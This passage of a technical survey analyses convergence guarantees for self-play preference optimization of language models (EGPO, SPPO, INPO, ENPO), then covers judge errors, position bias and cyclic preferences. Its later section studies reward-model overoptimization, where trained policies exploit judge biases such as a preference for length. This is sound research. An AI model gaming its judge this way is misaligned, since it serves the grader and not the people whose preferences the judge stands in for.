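- the distance the policy has just moved, which is at most ηG‖g‖ by A1;
- the distance from the policy to its best response, which is at most about √(2S/β), because the KL penalty keeps the best response close.

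The increase is therefore at most about ηG‖g‖ · √(S/(2β)). Both the increase and the improvement are proportional to η, so smaller steps cannot make the increase negligible relative to the improvement. If ε is zero, A3 implies ‖g‖ ≥ √(2mS), and the improvement outweighs the increase when βm > G²/4. The theorem's stricter requirement also covers the second-order terms in the step size.

For separate logits, the constants show how strong the penalty must be. There G = 1, and with a uniform reference over n responses

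m = β · exp(−2/β) / (n(n + 1))².

The condition βm ≥ 1 requires a β of about 13 for three responses and about 111 for ten. Since no response's log-ratio to the reference can exceed 1/β at the regularized equilibrium, a β of 13 limits the change in any probability to about 8 percent. The theorem then covers only training that barely changes the model, and its bound on the number of rounds needed to reduce suboptimality a thousandfold is about 37,000.

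### Is such a strong penalty necessary?

Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the condition reflects real instability or a weakness of the proof. A calculation not in their paper suggests that, near equilibrium, it is largely a weakness of the proof.

Suppose the network can represent the regularized equilibrium, and let δ be the small difference between the current weights and the equilibrium weights. With exact gradients, one round of self-play policy gradient changes δ by approximately

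η (JᵀDADJ − βF) δ, where D = diag(π) − ππᵀ and F = JᵀDJ.

The matrix JᵀDADJ is antisymmetric because A is, so to first order in η it rotates δ without changing its length. The other term shortens δ in every direction that affects the policy. So if F is non-degenerate at the equilibrium, any positive β gives local convergence when the steps are small enough.

In rock-paper-scissors with a = 1/2, separate logits, a uniform reference and β = 0.01, the step size 1/(2L) is about 0.19, and the squared distance to equilibrium shrinks by about 0.09 percent a round. At a step size of about 0.2, any β above roughly 0.003 is enough for convergence near the equilibrium, whereas the theorem requires a β of 13. The calculation does not guarantee convergence for a policy that starts far from the equilibrium.

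It also depends on drawing response pairs from the current policy. EGPO draws them uniformly, which replaces JᵀDADJ with JᵀCADJ, where C subtracts the mean. That matrix is generally not skew-symmetric, so it can lengthen δ as well as rotate it.

A small change to the earlier example makes this happen. The network now has a second weight φ and logits (θ, φ, −θ), so it can represent any policy that gives all three responses positive probability. The margin of scissors over paper is reduced to 1/8 and the other two margins stay at 1/2, so the equilibrium is (1/9, 4/9, 4/9). The reference policy is set to this equilibrium, which makes it the regularized equilibrium for every β.

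With uniformly drawn pairs, the equilibrium repels nearby policies at any step size η whenever β is below 1/24. EGPO's trial step does not prevent this, because it counters an outward drift of order η², and the drift here is of order η. At β = 0.02 and η = 0.14, a step size that EGPO's tabular theorem allows, the KL distance near the equilibrium grows by an average of about 0.75 percent a round. When each response has its own logit, the theorem guarantees that the distance shrinks by at least 0.28 percent a round. Self-play policy gradient on the same two weights converges locally at β = 0.02 for any step size below about 5.6.

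Both examples use tiny networks, but they show two ways shared weights can break a tabular guarantee. The one-weight network cannot represent the equilibrium, while the two-weight network can, but EGPO still moves away from it.

### A proximal outer loop

Tiapkin and colleagues remove the lower limit on β by adding an outer loop, using the standard proximal point method. Each outer step holds the current policy π_k fixed and adds a second KL penalty toward it, with weight β′. Self-play policy gradient then approximately solves the new game, and the result becomes π_{k+1}.

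The two penalties combine into one penalty of weight λ = β + β′ toward a geometric mixture of π_ref and π_k, so the inner game has the form that the earlier theorem covers, with λ in place of β. A large enough β′ satisfies the stability condition even if β is small. The extra penalty does not change the final target, because it vanishes at the regularized equilibrium, where π_k and π_{k+1} coincide. COMAL, by contrast, has no fixed reference, so its target is the equilibrium of the original game.

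When the inner solutions are exact, the KL distance to the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + β/(2β′) with each outer step. Approximate solutions add an error floor. Increasing β′ stabilizes the inner game but slows the outer loop. Raising λ to 13 when β = 0.1 requires β′ = 12.9, and the outer loop then needs up to about 1,800 steps, each with its own inner training run, to reduce the distance a thousandfold. This count assumes that the geometric mixture stays close to uniform, as the value 13 requires.

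Under the theorem for the combined method, the total numbers of rounds and comparisons grow with the required accuracy in the same way as for self-play policy gradient alone, for any β up to 1. These growth rates omit the constants, including their dependence on β. The method still relies on the other assumptions, in particular that a small gradient in weight space implies that the policy nearly solves the inner game. Tiapkin and colleagues establish this for the same two families: separate logits, and compatible policies with a non-degenerate Fisher matrix.

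### Could a language model satisfy the assumptions?

Fisher non-degeneracy, taken literally, fails for a standard transformer. In each attention head, the value and output matrices affect the model's predictions only through their product. Doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged, so some eigenvalues of F are zero. Low-rank adapters, which are often used to fine-tune language models, are also products of two matrices and have the same redundancy.

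This failure is not necessarily harmful. Training gains nothing from directions that leave the policy unchanged, and A3 could still hold if the remaining directions suffice. The spread of the other eigenvalues is a more serious problem. Near an equilibrium that a compatible class can represent, m is about β times the smallest relevant eigenvalue of F, and G² is at most the largest. Using the largest eigenvalue for G² turns the condition βm ≥ G² into, roughly,

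β ≥ √(largest eigenvalue / smallest eigenvalue).

The right side is at least 1 for any network. A β of 1 already prevents any response from becoming more than e times as likely as it is under the reference policy. In deep networks, the eigenvalues often differ by many orders of magnitude. Without the outer loop, the theorem is therefore unlikely to apply to a language model at the penalty strengths people use.

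Parts of the assumptions are measurable. The KL-penalized best response has a closed form, which gives

suboptimality(π) = β KL(π, π_ref) + β log E[exp((Aπ)(y)/β)],

with the expectation over responses y drawn from the reference. A researcher could estimate both terms by sampling responses and querying the judge, then compare the result with the squared length of the gradient. If the gradient were tiny while suboptimality remained large, that would rule out any useful version of A3 for the model.

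The test becomes less reliable as β shrinks. One response can receive up to exp(1/β) times the weight of another in the expectation, which is e¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.01. A sample of practical size would then probably miss the few responses that dominate the expectation, making the policy look closer to equilibrium than it is. Even a favourable result would cover only the network parameters reached during that training run, while A3 concerns all the parameters that training could reach.

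### Simulations with neural policies

Tiapkin and colleagues compared several algorithms on a synthetic game with neural policies. Each prompt is a random matrix, and the network chooses among a fixed set of responses. A formula sets the preference probabilities based on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry scores generally cannot reproduce them. Every prompt defines a different game, so the network has to generalize across games.

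The experiments included Online IPO, Nash-MD, EGPO, Online DPO (which assumes preferences follow a score), and Nash Prox, a practical version of the paper's proximal method. Nash Prox replaces periodic restarts of the outer loop with a slowly moving average of the network's past weights, and its second penalty pulls toward that average. The theorem does not cover this substitution.

Nash Prox reached the lowest suboptimality, averaged over 25 random seeds. Online DPO diverged, and every baseline's suboptimality rose and fell during training. Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that EGPO's two half-steps do not stabilize training with function approximation. Their conclusion is consistent with the two-weight example, in which the trial step cannot overcome the outward push, but the simulation does not isolate the cause of the instability.

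They also interpret the uneven curves as a direct demonstration that the stability condition is necessary, citing rock-paper-scissors runs in which suboptimality did not fall steadily when β was small. That inference is too strong, because a policy can converge while its suboptimality oscillates. One example is the game with equilibrium (1/9, 4/9, 4/9), separate logits, exact gradients and β = 0.01. Near equilibrium, self-play policy gradient with small steps spirals inward, but suboptimality can more than double within a quarter-turn before falling again. Similarly, Chen and colleagues base their analysis of OMWU on the KL distance because its duality gap fluctuates in their simulations.

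The extra penalty in Nash Prox evidently helped, but the proximal theorem does not account for the size of the benefit. This second penalty was ten times the first (β′ = 10β), for a total of 11β, which is below 1 unless β is at least 0.09. By Tiapkin and colleagues' own approximation, the schedule for the moving average corresponds to about three outer steps. Over three exact steps, the theorem guarantees a reduction of only about 14 percent in KL distance.

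Zhou and colleagues designed simulations with both tabular and neural policies, each with exact and estimated updates. The three experiments they highlight all use tabular policies with exact updates. They acknowledge that their design relies on separate logits, and they leave function approximation to future research.

Chen and colleagues tested OMWU on games with 100 responses and a neural policy. They built most of the games around randomly drawn policies that are equilibria by construction, so the full-support condition from their theorem holds. OMWU outperformed the other algorithms, but they claim no more than that for neural policies and report consistent linear convergence only in the tabular games. The other algorithms with a KL penalty, including EGPO, could at best level off at a gap set by β, which was 0.001. The nested methods SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge with ten inner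 gradient steps per round.

These games are an easier test of shared weights than the one by Tiapkin and colleagues. They have no prompts to generalize across, and even a modest network has more weights than the games have responses (100), so it can usually represent the equilibrium. The updates still pass through JJᵀ. A language model would test both the effect of JJᵀ and a policy class that may not contain the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to reproduce their result on language-model fine-tuning.

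## What happens when preference probabilities are estimated from a few comparisons?

The updates in the tabular proofs use the margin of each response y against the current policy, (Aπₜ)(y). This can't be computed for a language model because it would require comparing y with every response the model might give. In practice, the trainer draws one response y′ from πₜ, asks the judge which is better, and records 1 if y wins and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this outcome is (Pπₜ)(y), the win probability the update uses, so the estimate is unbiased. Its variance can be as high as 1/4, and averaging k independent comparisons divides the variance by k.

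The margins are small relative to this noise. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, paper's margin against the rock-heavy policy is 1/8, but a single comparison has a standard deviation of 0.48. It takes about 60 comparisons to reduce the standard error to half the margin. A judge that reports probabilities instead of verdicts only reduces the standard deviation to 0.41, since most of the noise comes from the choice of opponent.

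### SPPO's estimator

SPPO draws K responses to each prompt from πₜ and has the judge compare them with one another. It estimates each response's win probability by averaging its results against all K samples, so the same responses serve as candidates and opponents. Wu and colleagues use K = 5, which gives each response four opponents besides itself. In the example above, four yes-or-no comparisons give a standard error of 0.24, about twice paper's margin.

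The update also contains a normalizing constant. Written with P, multiplicative weights sets

log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) = η(Pπₜ)(y) − log Z,

where Z sums over all possible responses. Wu and colleagues replace log Z with η/2. The target for each log-ratio then becomes η times the estimated margin, and SPPO fits the log-ratios to these targets by least squares.

Replacing the true constant with η/2 is accurate for small steps, because the true constant exceeds η/2 only by the log Zₜ of the earlier drift calculation, which lies between 0 and η²/8. In the example with η = 1, the excess is 0.004. But language-model runs take much larger steps. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs INPO with η between about 133 and 1,067. At η = 133, the general bounds allow an error of up to 67 in log Z. With such an error, no policy can meet all the targets,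 because the probabilities they imply add up to more than 1.

REBEL, an algorithm that Gao and colleagues proposed at about the same time, avoids the constant by fitting the difference between two responses' log-ratios, where log Z cancels. Wu and colleagues decided against this approach because a pairwise loss can widen the gap between two responses without making the better one more likely.

### EGPO's noise floor

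Zhou and colleagues prove a version of the EGPO theorem for estimated margins. They assume that the errors average to zero, are independent across responses, and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². With n possible responses, the expected distance to the regularized equilibrium after T rounds satisfies

E[KL(π_β, π_T)] ≤ (1 − ηβ)ᵀ KL(π_β, π₀) + 4σ² log(3n)/β.

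The rate is the same as with exact margins, but the last term does not shrink as training continues.

One yes-or-no comparison per response gives σ² = 1/4. With β = 0.1 and ten responses, the floor is about 34 nats. That guarantees nothing useful, because the uniform policy is within log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of any policy before training starts. Lowering the floor to 0.1 nats takes about 340 comparisons per response in each half-step, or 6,800 a round. A thousandfold reduction takes 1,450 rounds under the theorem, for a total of nearly 10 million comparisons. With a million possible responses, a single round would take about 3 billion comparisons.

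In the same example, the floor for the regularized duality gap is much higher, about 71,000. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 710,000 comparisons per response in each half-step.

These figures overstate the damage that noise does. The KL floor does not depend on the step size, although small steps normally let errors cancel over many rounds. In the proof, the errors ε and ε′ of the two half-steps add

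η Σ (ε′(y) − ε(y)) (πₜ₊₁(y) − π̂ₜ(y))

to the term M. This is at most η² times the square of the largest entry of ε′ − ε, plus half of KL(πₜ₊₁, π̂ₜ), and the proof already subtracts that KL term in full. Together with the sharper bound on the entries of A from the tabular analysis, this gives a floor of at most

4ησ² log(5.5n)/β

when η ≤ 1 and η(β + 1/2) ≤ 1. The floor now shrinks with the step size. With one comparison per response, η = 0.0025 brings it to 0.1 nats. A thousandfold reduction then takes about 28,000 rounds but only about 550,000 comparisons, a small fraction of the 10 million above.

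Even this bound can be loose. Suppose all ten responses are equally good and the reference is uniform, so that every comparison is a coin flip and the equilibrium is the reference. The logits then follow a random walk, and the penalty keeps pulling them back. At η = 0.047, with one comparison per response, the KL distance averages about 0.03, while the published floor is 34.

All of these counts assume that each response has its own estimate. A language model almost never produces the same long response twice, so training cannot collect 340 comparisons for any one of them. The model's shared weights pool evidence from similar responses and from different prompts. Pooling reduces noise, but it introduces bias when the network treats two responses alike even though their margins differ. The theorem allows only errors that average to zero, so it covers neither this bias nor systematic mistakes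 by the judge.

### Batches that grow during training

Self-play policy gradient uses one comparison per pair of responses and averages the gradient over a batch of pairs. When the objective is fixed, each step makes progress proportional to the step size η, while noise in the gradient adds error proportional to η². Shrinking η therefore eventually removes the effect of the noise.

In self-play, a noisy step also moves the best response. Tiapkin and colleagues bound the resulting drift by a term of order η times the squared noise, where η is the step size. Reducing η shrinks this term no faster than it shrinks the progress, so in their analysis the batches must also grow. Their theorem uses step sizes of order 1/(mt) and batches of order t/m in round t, where m is the constant from the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition.

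Over T rounds, the batches add up to a number of comparisons proportional to T². For a single prompt and separate logits, reaching suboptimality ε takes on the order of 1/ε rounds and hence ε⁻² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. With many prompts and a compatible policy class with a non-degenerate Fisher matrix, it takes on the order of ε⁻² rounds and ε⁻⁴ comparisons. Reducing the suboptimality tenfold therefore requires about 100 times as many comparisons in the single-prompt setting and 10,000 times as many in the many-prompt setting. The rates differ because log-ratios to the reference can be extreme on some prompts. The many-prompt analysis clips them at a level of order 1/√ε instead of log(1/ε), and the larger values make the gradient noisier.

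The need for growing batches may be a weakness of the proof, like the lower limit on β. The bound on the drift counts every noisy movement as harmful, but to first order the effects of zero-mean noise cancel on average. Fixed batches with shrinking steps should therefore be enough near equilibrium, though the question remains open far from it. In rock-paper-scissors with separate logits and a uniform reference, the linearized update settles at a KL distance of about η/(48βB) from equilibrium, where η is the step size and B is the number of pairs per batch. With η = 0.2, β = 0.1 and a single pair per update, that distance is about 0.04, and halving the step size halves it.

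Language-model experiments use the same amount of data in every round:

| Run | Prompts | Responses and comparisons per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Wu and colleagues | 60,000 in total | 5 responses, compared with one another |
| INPO, Nan and colleagues | 20,000 per round, 3 rounds | 8 responses, with the 30 percent of candidate pairs that have the smallest reward margins dropped |
| DENPO, Nan and colleagues | 20,000 per round, 3 rounds | 2 responses and 4 comparison responses |

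The lack of growth in batch size matters little in such short runs, since the third batch in the theorem is only three times the size of the first. The factor 1/m matters more because it can be very large for a network whose Fisher matrix has very small eigenvalues, and nobody has measured it for these models.

### Responses that never come up

More comparisons per response do not help with responses that the trainer never samples. EGPO's noise theorem assumes an estimate for every possible response in every half-step. EGPO's single gradient steps match the tabular update only if the trainer draws response pairs uniformly.

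With separate logits and pairs drawn from the policy itself, the gradient for the logit of y is instead proportional to

π(y) · (r(y) − average of r under π),

where r is the residual that vanishes at equilibrium. A response with probability e⁻²⁵ then moves e²⁵ times more slowly than it would if its probability were close to 1.

Sampling text uniformly would produce almost nothing but gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues aim for a uniform distribution over meaningful responses. They approximate it by sampling from the current policy at temperature 2, using only the ten most likely tokens at each position. Temperature 2 takes the square root of each token probability before renormalizing, which roughly halves differences in log-probability. A response that was 40 nats less likely than another is still about 20 nats less likely, which makes it nearly 500 million times rarer. A response that needs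 a token outside the top ten can never be sampled.

Tiapkin and colleagues call uniform sampling impractical for language models and sample responses from the policy instead. This also helps with stability, as in the two-weight network, but it yields almost no comparisons for responses the policy rarely produces.

Nan and colleagues prove that this can be very costly. They construct a game in which INPO, sampling n responses per round from its own policies, fails for T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

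4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · exp(1/(4β)).

Failure means the duality gap of every policy INPO produces stays above a constant. Under a weak penalty, the regularized equilibrium can favour a response that the reference almost never gives, and INPO learns nothing about that response until it samples it. At β = 0.1 the result is uninformative, because the right side is at most 12. At β = 0.01 INPO can draw 1.8 billion samples and still fail with probability 90 percent. Nan and colleagues' own language-model runs use β of 0.0025 or less, where exp(1/(4β)) is at least e¹⁰⁰. This is a worst-case result, and a network that generalizes well might favour a good response before producing it.

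### Last-iterate rates from played pairs

Game theorists study a simpler version of the problem, called bandit feedback. The game is an unknown table with d actions per player, and each round reveals only the noisy payoff of the two actions played. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2025) examines how fast the last iterate can converge when neither player sees the other's action. According to the summary in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026), the gap of the average iterate after t rounds can fall like t^(−1/2), but that of the last iterate falls no faster than t^(−1/3) in expectation, or t^(−1/4) with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 100 rounds for the average iterate, and at least 1,000 (in expectation) or 10,000 (with high probability) for the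 last iterate.

Last-iterate convergence is harder because the players must use a good policy in every round, but learning about the game requires them to try bad actions. A three-response game adapted from Hait and colleagues shows this conflict. Response 1 always beats response 2 and ties with response 3. Response 2 beats response 3 by a tiny unknown margin. Whether "always answer 3" is an equilibrium depends on that margin, and the only way to measure it is to keep playing response 2, which always loses to response 1.

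In preference training, the algorithm picks both responses and so knows both. Hait and colleagues prove that this information restores the t^(−1/2) rate for the last iterate with high probability. Their algorithm works in epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch, it estimates the payoff table from the previous epoch's data and solves the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty, which keeps every action's probability above zero. It then plays that solution throughout the epoch.

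Their bound on the gap is of order d²/√t. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves it to √(d/t), which reduces the comparisons needed for a gap of ε from order d⁴/ε² to order d/ε², up to logarithms. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case. However, the constants are large. For ten actions at 95 percent confidence, the first phase of Zhang's algorithm lasts at least 48 million rounds and guarantees only that the gap is at most half the maximum.

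Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, take a different route, called A2L. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm in the background and plays the running average of its policies, so the last policy played is the average iterate of the hidden run. Margins are linear in the opponent's policy, so each player can recover the margins against the newest hidden policy by subtraction:

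uₜ = t · ūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁),

where ūₜ contains the margins against the opponent's running average. With exact margins, the gap falls like log d/T.

When payoffs are sampled, the subtraction multiplies any error in ūₜ by about t. A2L therefore holds each average fixed for a number of rounds proportional to t⁴ and mixes in a 1/t share of uniform play, which gives each action on the order of t³ samples. The multiplied error is then of order t^(−1/2), small enough for the analysis. But reaching the t-th average takes about t⁵ rounds, so the rate is only T^(−1/5).

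Much of this difficulty arises because the bounds cover every policy played. Users who talk to the model while it learns need that guarantee, but a laboratory that releases one policy after training does not, and it can collect comparisons using policies it would never deploy. Cai and colleagues point out that, if only the final round counts, a player can run any no-regret algorithm and switch to the average at the end. As with A2L, the laboratory would still face the earlier problem of turning an average into one network.

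The dependence on d is harder to avoid. Zhang's matching lower bound means that learning a table with one row per possible text would take an impossibly large number of comparisons. A useful guarantee for language models therefore has to assume that evidence about some responses is also informative about others.

### Exploring on purpose

Nan and colleagues assume that the finite class of policies searched by their algorithm, ENPO, contains the equilibrium and the exact mirror-descent update for any member not already close to the equilibrium. The one-weight network violates this assumption.

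ENPO trains a second policy, the explorer, alongside the main one. In each round, it pairs responses from earlier policies with responses from the explorer and estimates how often each beats the current policy. It then fits the next policy to the mirror-descent target, with an added term that raises the likelihood of the current policy's samples to keep the update from moving too far. Finally, it chooses a new explorer whose responses would best reveal where the new policy and its alternatives disagree in ways the existing data don't resolve.

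The resulting bound has no factor of exp(1/β). After T rounds, the gap is at most of order 1/√T, up to logarithms and other constants. This bound applies to the uniform mixture of all policies or to the best policy from any round, but not to the last policy. Finding the best policy also requires estimating how badly each one could lose to its strongest opponent.

In each round, ENPO re-estimates the win rates of all the responses it has paired so far against the new policy. This takes about t³ comparisons in round t, so round 100 needs about a million and the first 100 rounds together need about 26 million. The number of rounds T has to grow like ε⁻², so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of ε⁻⁸ comparisons.

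A variant, BENPO, fits an explicit preference model and solves the estimated game in each round. Nan and colleagues prove that the gaps of its policies over T rounds sum to at most a constant times log T, so at most that constant times (log T)/ε of the policies can have a gap above ε. If T is large, a randomly chosen checkpoint therefore probably has a small gap, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the last one does. Multiplicative weights has no such guarantee for its individual policies.

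Neither algorithm is practical for a language model, so Nan and colleagues fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a simplified version, DENPO. It replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes little compute. On Arena-Hard, a 500-prompt benchmark of win rates against GPT-4, the best DENPO setting averages 55.1 percent over three training runs and the best INPO setting averages 50.8 percent, with standard deviations of about 2 points.

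The improvement fits their account, but exploration may not be the only cause, because DENPO also adds the stabilizing term. The runs also don't test cyclic preferences, because the training feedback comes from a reward model that gives each response a single score. The benchmark results are for the policy after the third round, and ENPO's theorem gives no guarantee for the last policy even when every step is exact.

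## Does reaching the judge's equilibrium mean satisfying people?

Every convergence theorem for the preference game concerns the preference matrix the algorithm receives. In most language-model runs, a judge supplies that matrix, so even an algorithm that converges perfectly finds the equilibrium of the judge's preferences rather than people's. Collecting more comparisons from the judge averages out sampling noise but doesn't correct the judge's errors.

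### What a judge's error costs

Let P hold the probabilities with which people prefer one response to another, and P̂ the judge's version of them. Suppose no entry of P̂ is wrong by more than δ. The margin of a response y against a policy π is a weighted average of such entries, so it cannot be wrong by more than δ either:

(Aπ)(y) ≤ (Âπ)(y) + δ, where Â = P̂ − 1/2.

Taking the maximum over y and doubling both sides gives

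gap(π) ≤ gap_judge(π) + 2δ.

At the judge's equilibrium the judge's gap is zero, but people may still prefer the best opponent with probability 1/2 + δ. With δ = 0.1, a policy at this equilibrium can lose 60 percent of its comparisons against that opponent. No better bound holds in general. For example, if people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.6 and the judge rates them equal, every policy is an equilibrium for the judge, including "always answer 2".

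The three groups of raters from the start show a less extreme case. Their pooled preferences form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 2/3. If the judge overstates the probability of scissors beating paper by 0.1 and understates the other two win probabilities by 0.1 each, its equilibrium policy answers rock two thirds of the time instead of one third. People then prefer paper to that policy's answers 58 percent of the time.

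The regularized gap also changes by at most 2δ, because the penalties do not depend on the judge. In addition, the penalty limits how far the judge's errors can move the policy. Let π and π̂ be the regularized equilibria for people and for the judge. Subtracting their equilibrium equations gives

log π − log π̂ = (Aπ − Âπ̂)/β + constant.

Multiplying both sides by π − π̂ and summing over responses turns the left side into KL(π, π̂) + KL(π̂, π), which by Pinsker's inequality is at least the square of the L1 distance between the policies. On the right, the part that involves A(π − π̂) vanishes because A is antisymmetric, and the rest is at most δ/β times the same distance. The L1 distance is therefore at most δ/β. With β = δ = 0.1, the bound allows the two equilibria to differ in where they place up to half of the probability. With β = 0.01 and the same δ, the bound is 10, which rules nothing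 out because the L1 distance between two policies is never more than 2.

Published agreement rates do not determine δ. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and one human annotator disagreed on 58 of 500 response pairs, or 12 percent. This rate is an average over pairs from existing models, while δ is a maximum over all pairs, including those that only an optimized policy would produce. Agreement rates also compare verdicts rather than probabilities. If people prefer y with probability 0.55, a judge that always picks y agrees with the majority every time, yet its entry of 1 is wrong by 0.45.

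A more practical version of the bound applies to a single opponent q. People prefer q to the judge's equilibrium with probability at most 1/2 plus the judge's average error on pairs of responses, one from each. Researchers can measure this for any rival model by having people compare its responses with the trained model's.

### Why the error grows during training

A judge learns from comparisons between responses that an earlier model wrote. Training then moves the policy toward responses the judge rates highly, many of which the judge overrates.

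Small errors can also add up. Suppose people do not care about length, but the judge prefers each response to one that is 10 percent shorter with probability 0.55. If the judge's log-odds add up, as they do under Bradley-Terry, then after ten such steps the response is 2.9 times as long and the judge prefers it to the original with probability 0.88. The judge's error has grown from 0.05 for one step to 0.38 for ten. Without a penalty, the judge's equilibrium is the longest response available, even if the preference at each step is slight.

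*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result for scalar reward models: the learned model's score almost always keeps rising, while the true score improves only at first and then often declines. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this over four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, judges with 70 or 160 million parameters were trained on its preference labels, and a 410-million-parameter language model was trained against those judges. In the first round, the score the stand-in gave the policy fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. The mismatch between the stand-in's and the judge's score distributions shrank at first, then grew again as the policy moved further away. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first.

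Each round, Wolf and colleagues collected new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrained the judge. Training it on all the data so far narrowed the gap most, but improvement slowed after three rounds and some over-optimization remained. The most reliable approach also restarted the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model every round. Runs that continued from the previous round's policy did not recover after over-optimizing, even with new judges. SPPO takes the riskier option on both counts, keeping one judge throughout and starting each round from the last policy. The experiment used small models and ordinary reinforcement learning on a score, so the 200-nat threshold may not carry over to self-play.

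For SPPO itself, *RSPO* reports results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares responses with those of a fixed model. The training judge was PairRM, which Wu and colleagues also used:

| Policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before training | 14.7% | 17.1% | 1,676 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 23.5% | 24.8% | 1,855 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 27.6% | 26.9% | 2,019 |
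| SPPO, round 3 | 31.0% | 28.5% | 2,163 |

The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for the GPT-4 judge's preference for long answers. Between rounds 1 and 3, the raw win rate rose by 7.5 points and the adjusted rate by 3.7, so length accounts for about half of the apparent gain. In a nine-round replication, the adjusted rate peaked at round 3 and then declined. A KL penalty toward the reference policy reduced this decline.

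*RSPO* suggests that the decline may come from over-optimizing PairRM. Drift is another possible cause, since multiplicative weights without a penalty can move away from equilibrium even with a perfect judge. The self-play win rate can't distinguish the two explanations, because a policy's win rate against itself is 1/2 in every round. Scoring each checkpoint against a fixed opponent with both judges would help. If over-optimization is the cause, the win rate should keep rising under PairRM while falling under the other judge.

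*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in a judge called Skywork but found it in three other models. Using a judge without this bias would remove one route to over-optimization but not the others.

### Position bias

The preference game assumes that P(y, y′) + P(y′, y) = 1, but a language-model judge often changes its verdict when the order of the two responses is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presented 1,120 answer pairs in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 76 percent of pairs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44 percent with Qwen-3-4B and 25 percent with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. A panel of open-weight judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) chose different winners for 55 percent of swapped pairs, and eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026) had an average error of 31 percent after swaps.

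The direction and strength of the bias depend on the judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose the second position in both orders for 794 of them and the first position for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 such verdicts and favored the second position much less strongly.

To see what this does to the proofs, let J(y, y′) be the probability that the judge picks y when y comes first, and suppose the trainer always puts the candidate first and the opponent second. J − 1/2 then splits into an antisymmetric part, which behaves like A, and a symmetric part

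S(y, y′) = (J(y, y′) + J(y′, y) − 1)/2.

If S is the same for every pair, it adds a constant to every response's payoff, and normalization removes it. If S varies, the sum Σ v(y)(Sv)(y) remains in the third line of the EGPO proof, where everything canceled under antisymmetry. Swamy and colleagues' argument for using one model instead of two also fails, because the game is no longer the same from the first and second positions.

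The following unpublished calculation applies the tabular INPO update to rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference. The judge picks the first of two identical responses with probability 1/2 + s but otherwise has no position bias. Each response y then gets a bonus of s · π(y), so common responses become more common. Near the equilibrium, this bonus pushes the policy away at a rate of ηs/3 per round, while the penalty pulls it back at a rate of ηβ. The equilibrium therefore repels the policy at any step size once s exceeds 3β. At that threshold, the judge picks the first of two identical responses 80 percent of the time for β = 0.1 and 53 percent of the time for β = 0.01. A judge that favours the second of two identical responses penalizes common responses instead.

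Language models rarely repeat a long response exactly, but they often produce close variants, and position bias tends to be worse when a judge compares those. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that verdicts were generally more consistent across the two presentation orders when the models being compared differed widely in quality.

Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results, or choosing the order at random, makes the expected matrix antisymmetric again. The theorems then apply to the judge, but the judge is not necessarily accurate. If it picks whichever response comes first, the average is 1/2 no matter how good the responses are. Swapping the order also leaves other biases in place. *Who Judges Matters* found that judges gave models from their own family more support than other judges gave the same models, by 6.7 percentage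 points overall.

### Whose cycles are these?

A symmetric judge can still have cyclic preferences. Xu and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval instructions with two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' responses in pairs. It judged each pair in both orders, twice per order. The table gives the share of cases that violated transitivity and two later measurements.

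| Measurement | Judge | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, four sets of three models | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar, coherence of summaries | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% |
| | Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% |
| | Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M*, long answers to questions | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |

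Deciding three comparisons by coin flip would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to chance. The order in which responses were shown affected at least one of its comparisons on more than 96 percent of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even where order made no difference, and it produced the most when all three models were of similar quality. Averaged over all instructions, its preferences among 20 models contained no cycles. That average is weak evidence about the preference game, because each prompt in the game has its own matrix.

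Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge and criterion, between 33 and 67 percent of documents had at least one cycle. The rates per triple were low, but eight summaries form 56 triples, so a rate of 2 percent means an average of about one cycle per document. SPPO's five responses per prompt form ten triples, so a rate of 4 percent would mean about 0.4 cycles per prompt. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) shows that newer judges are not always more consistent, although its questions differ from those in the other two measurements.

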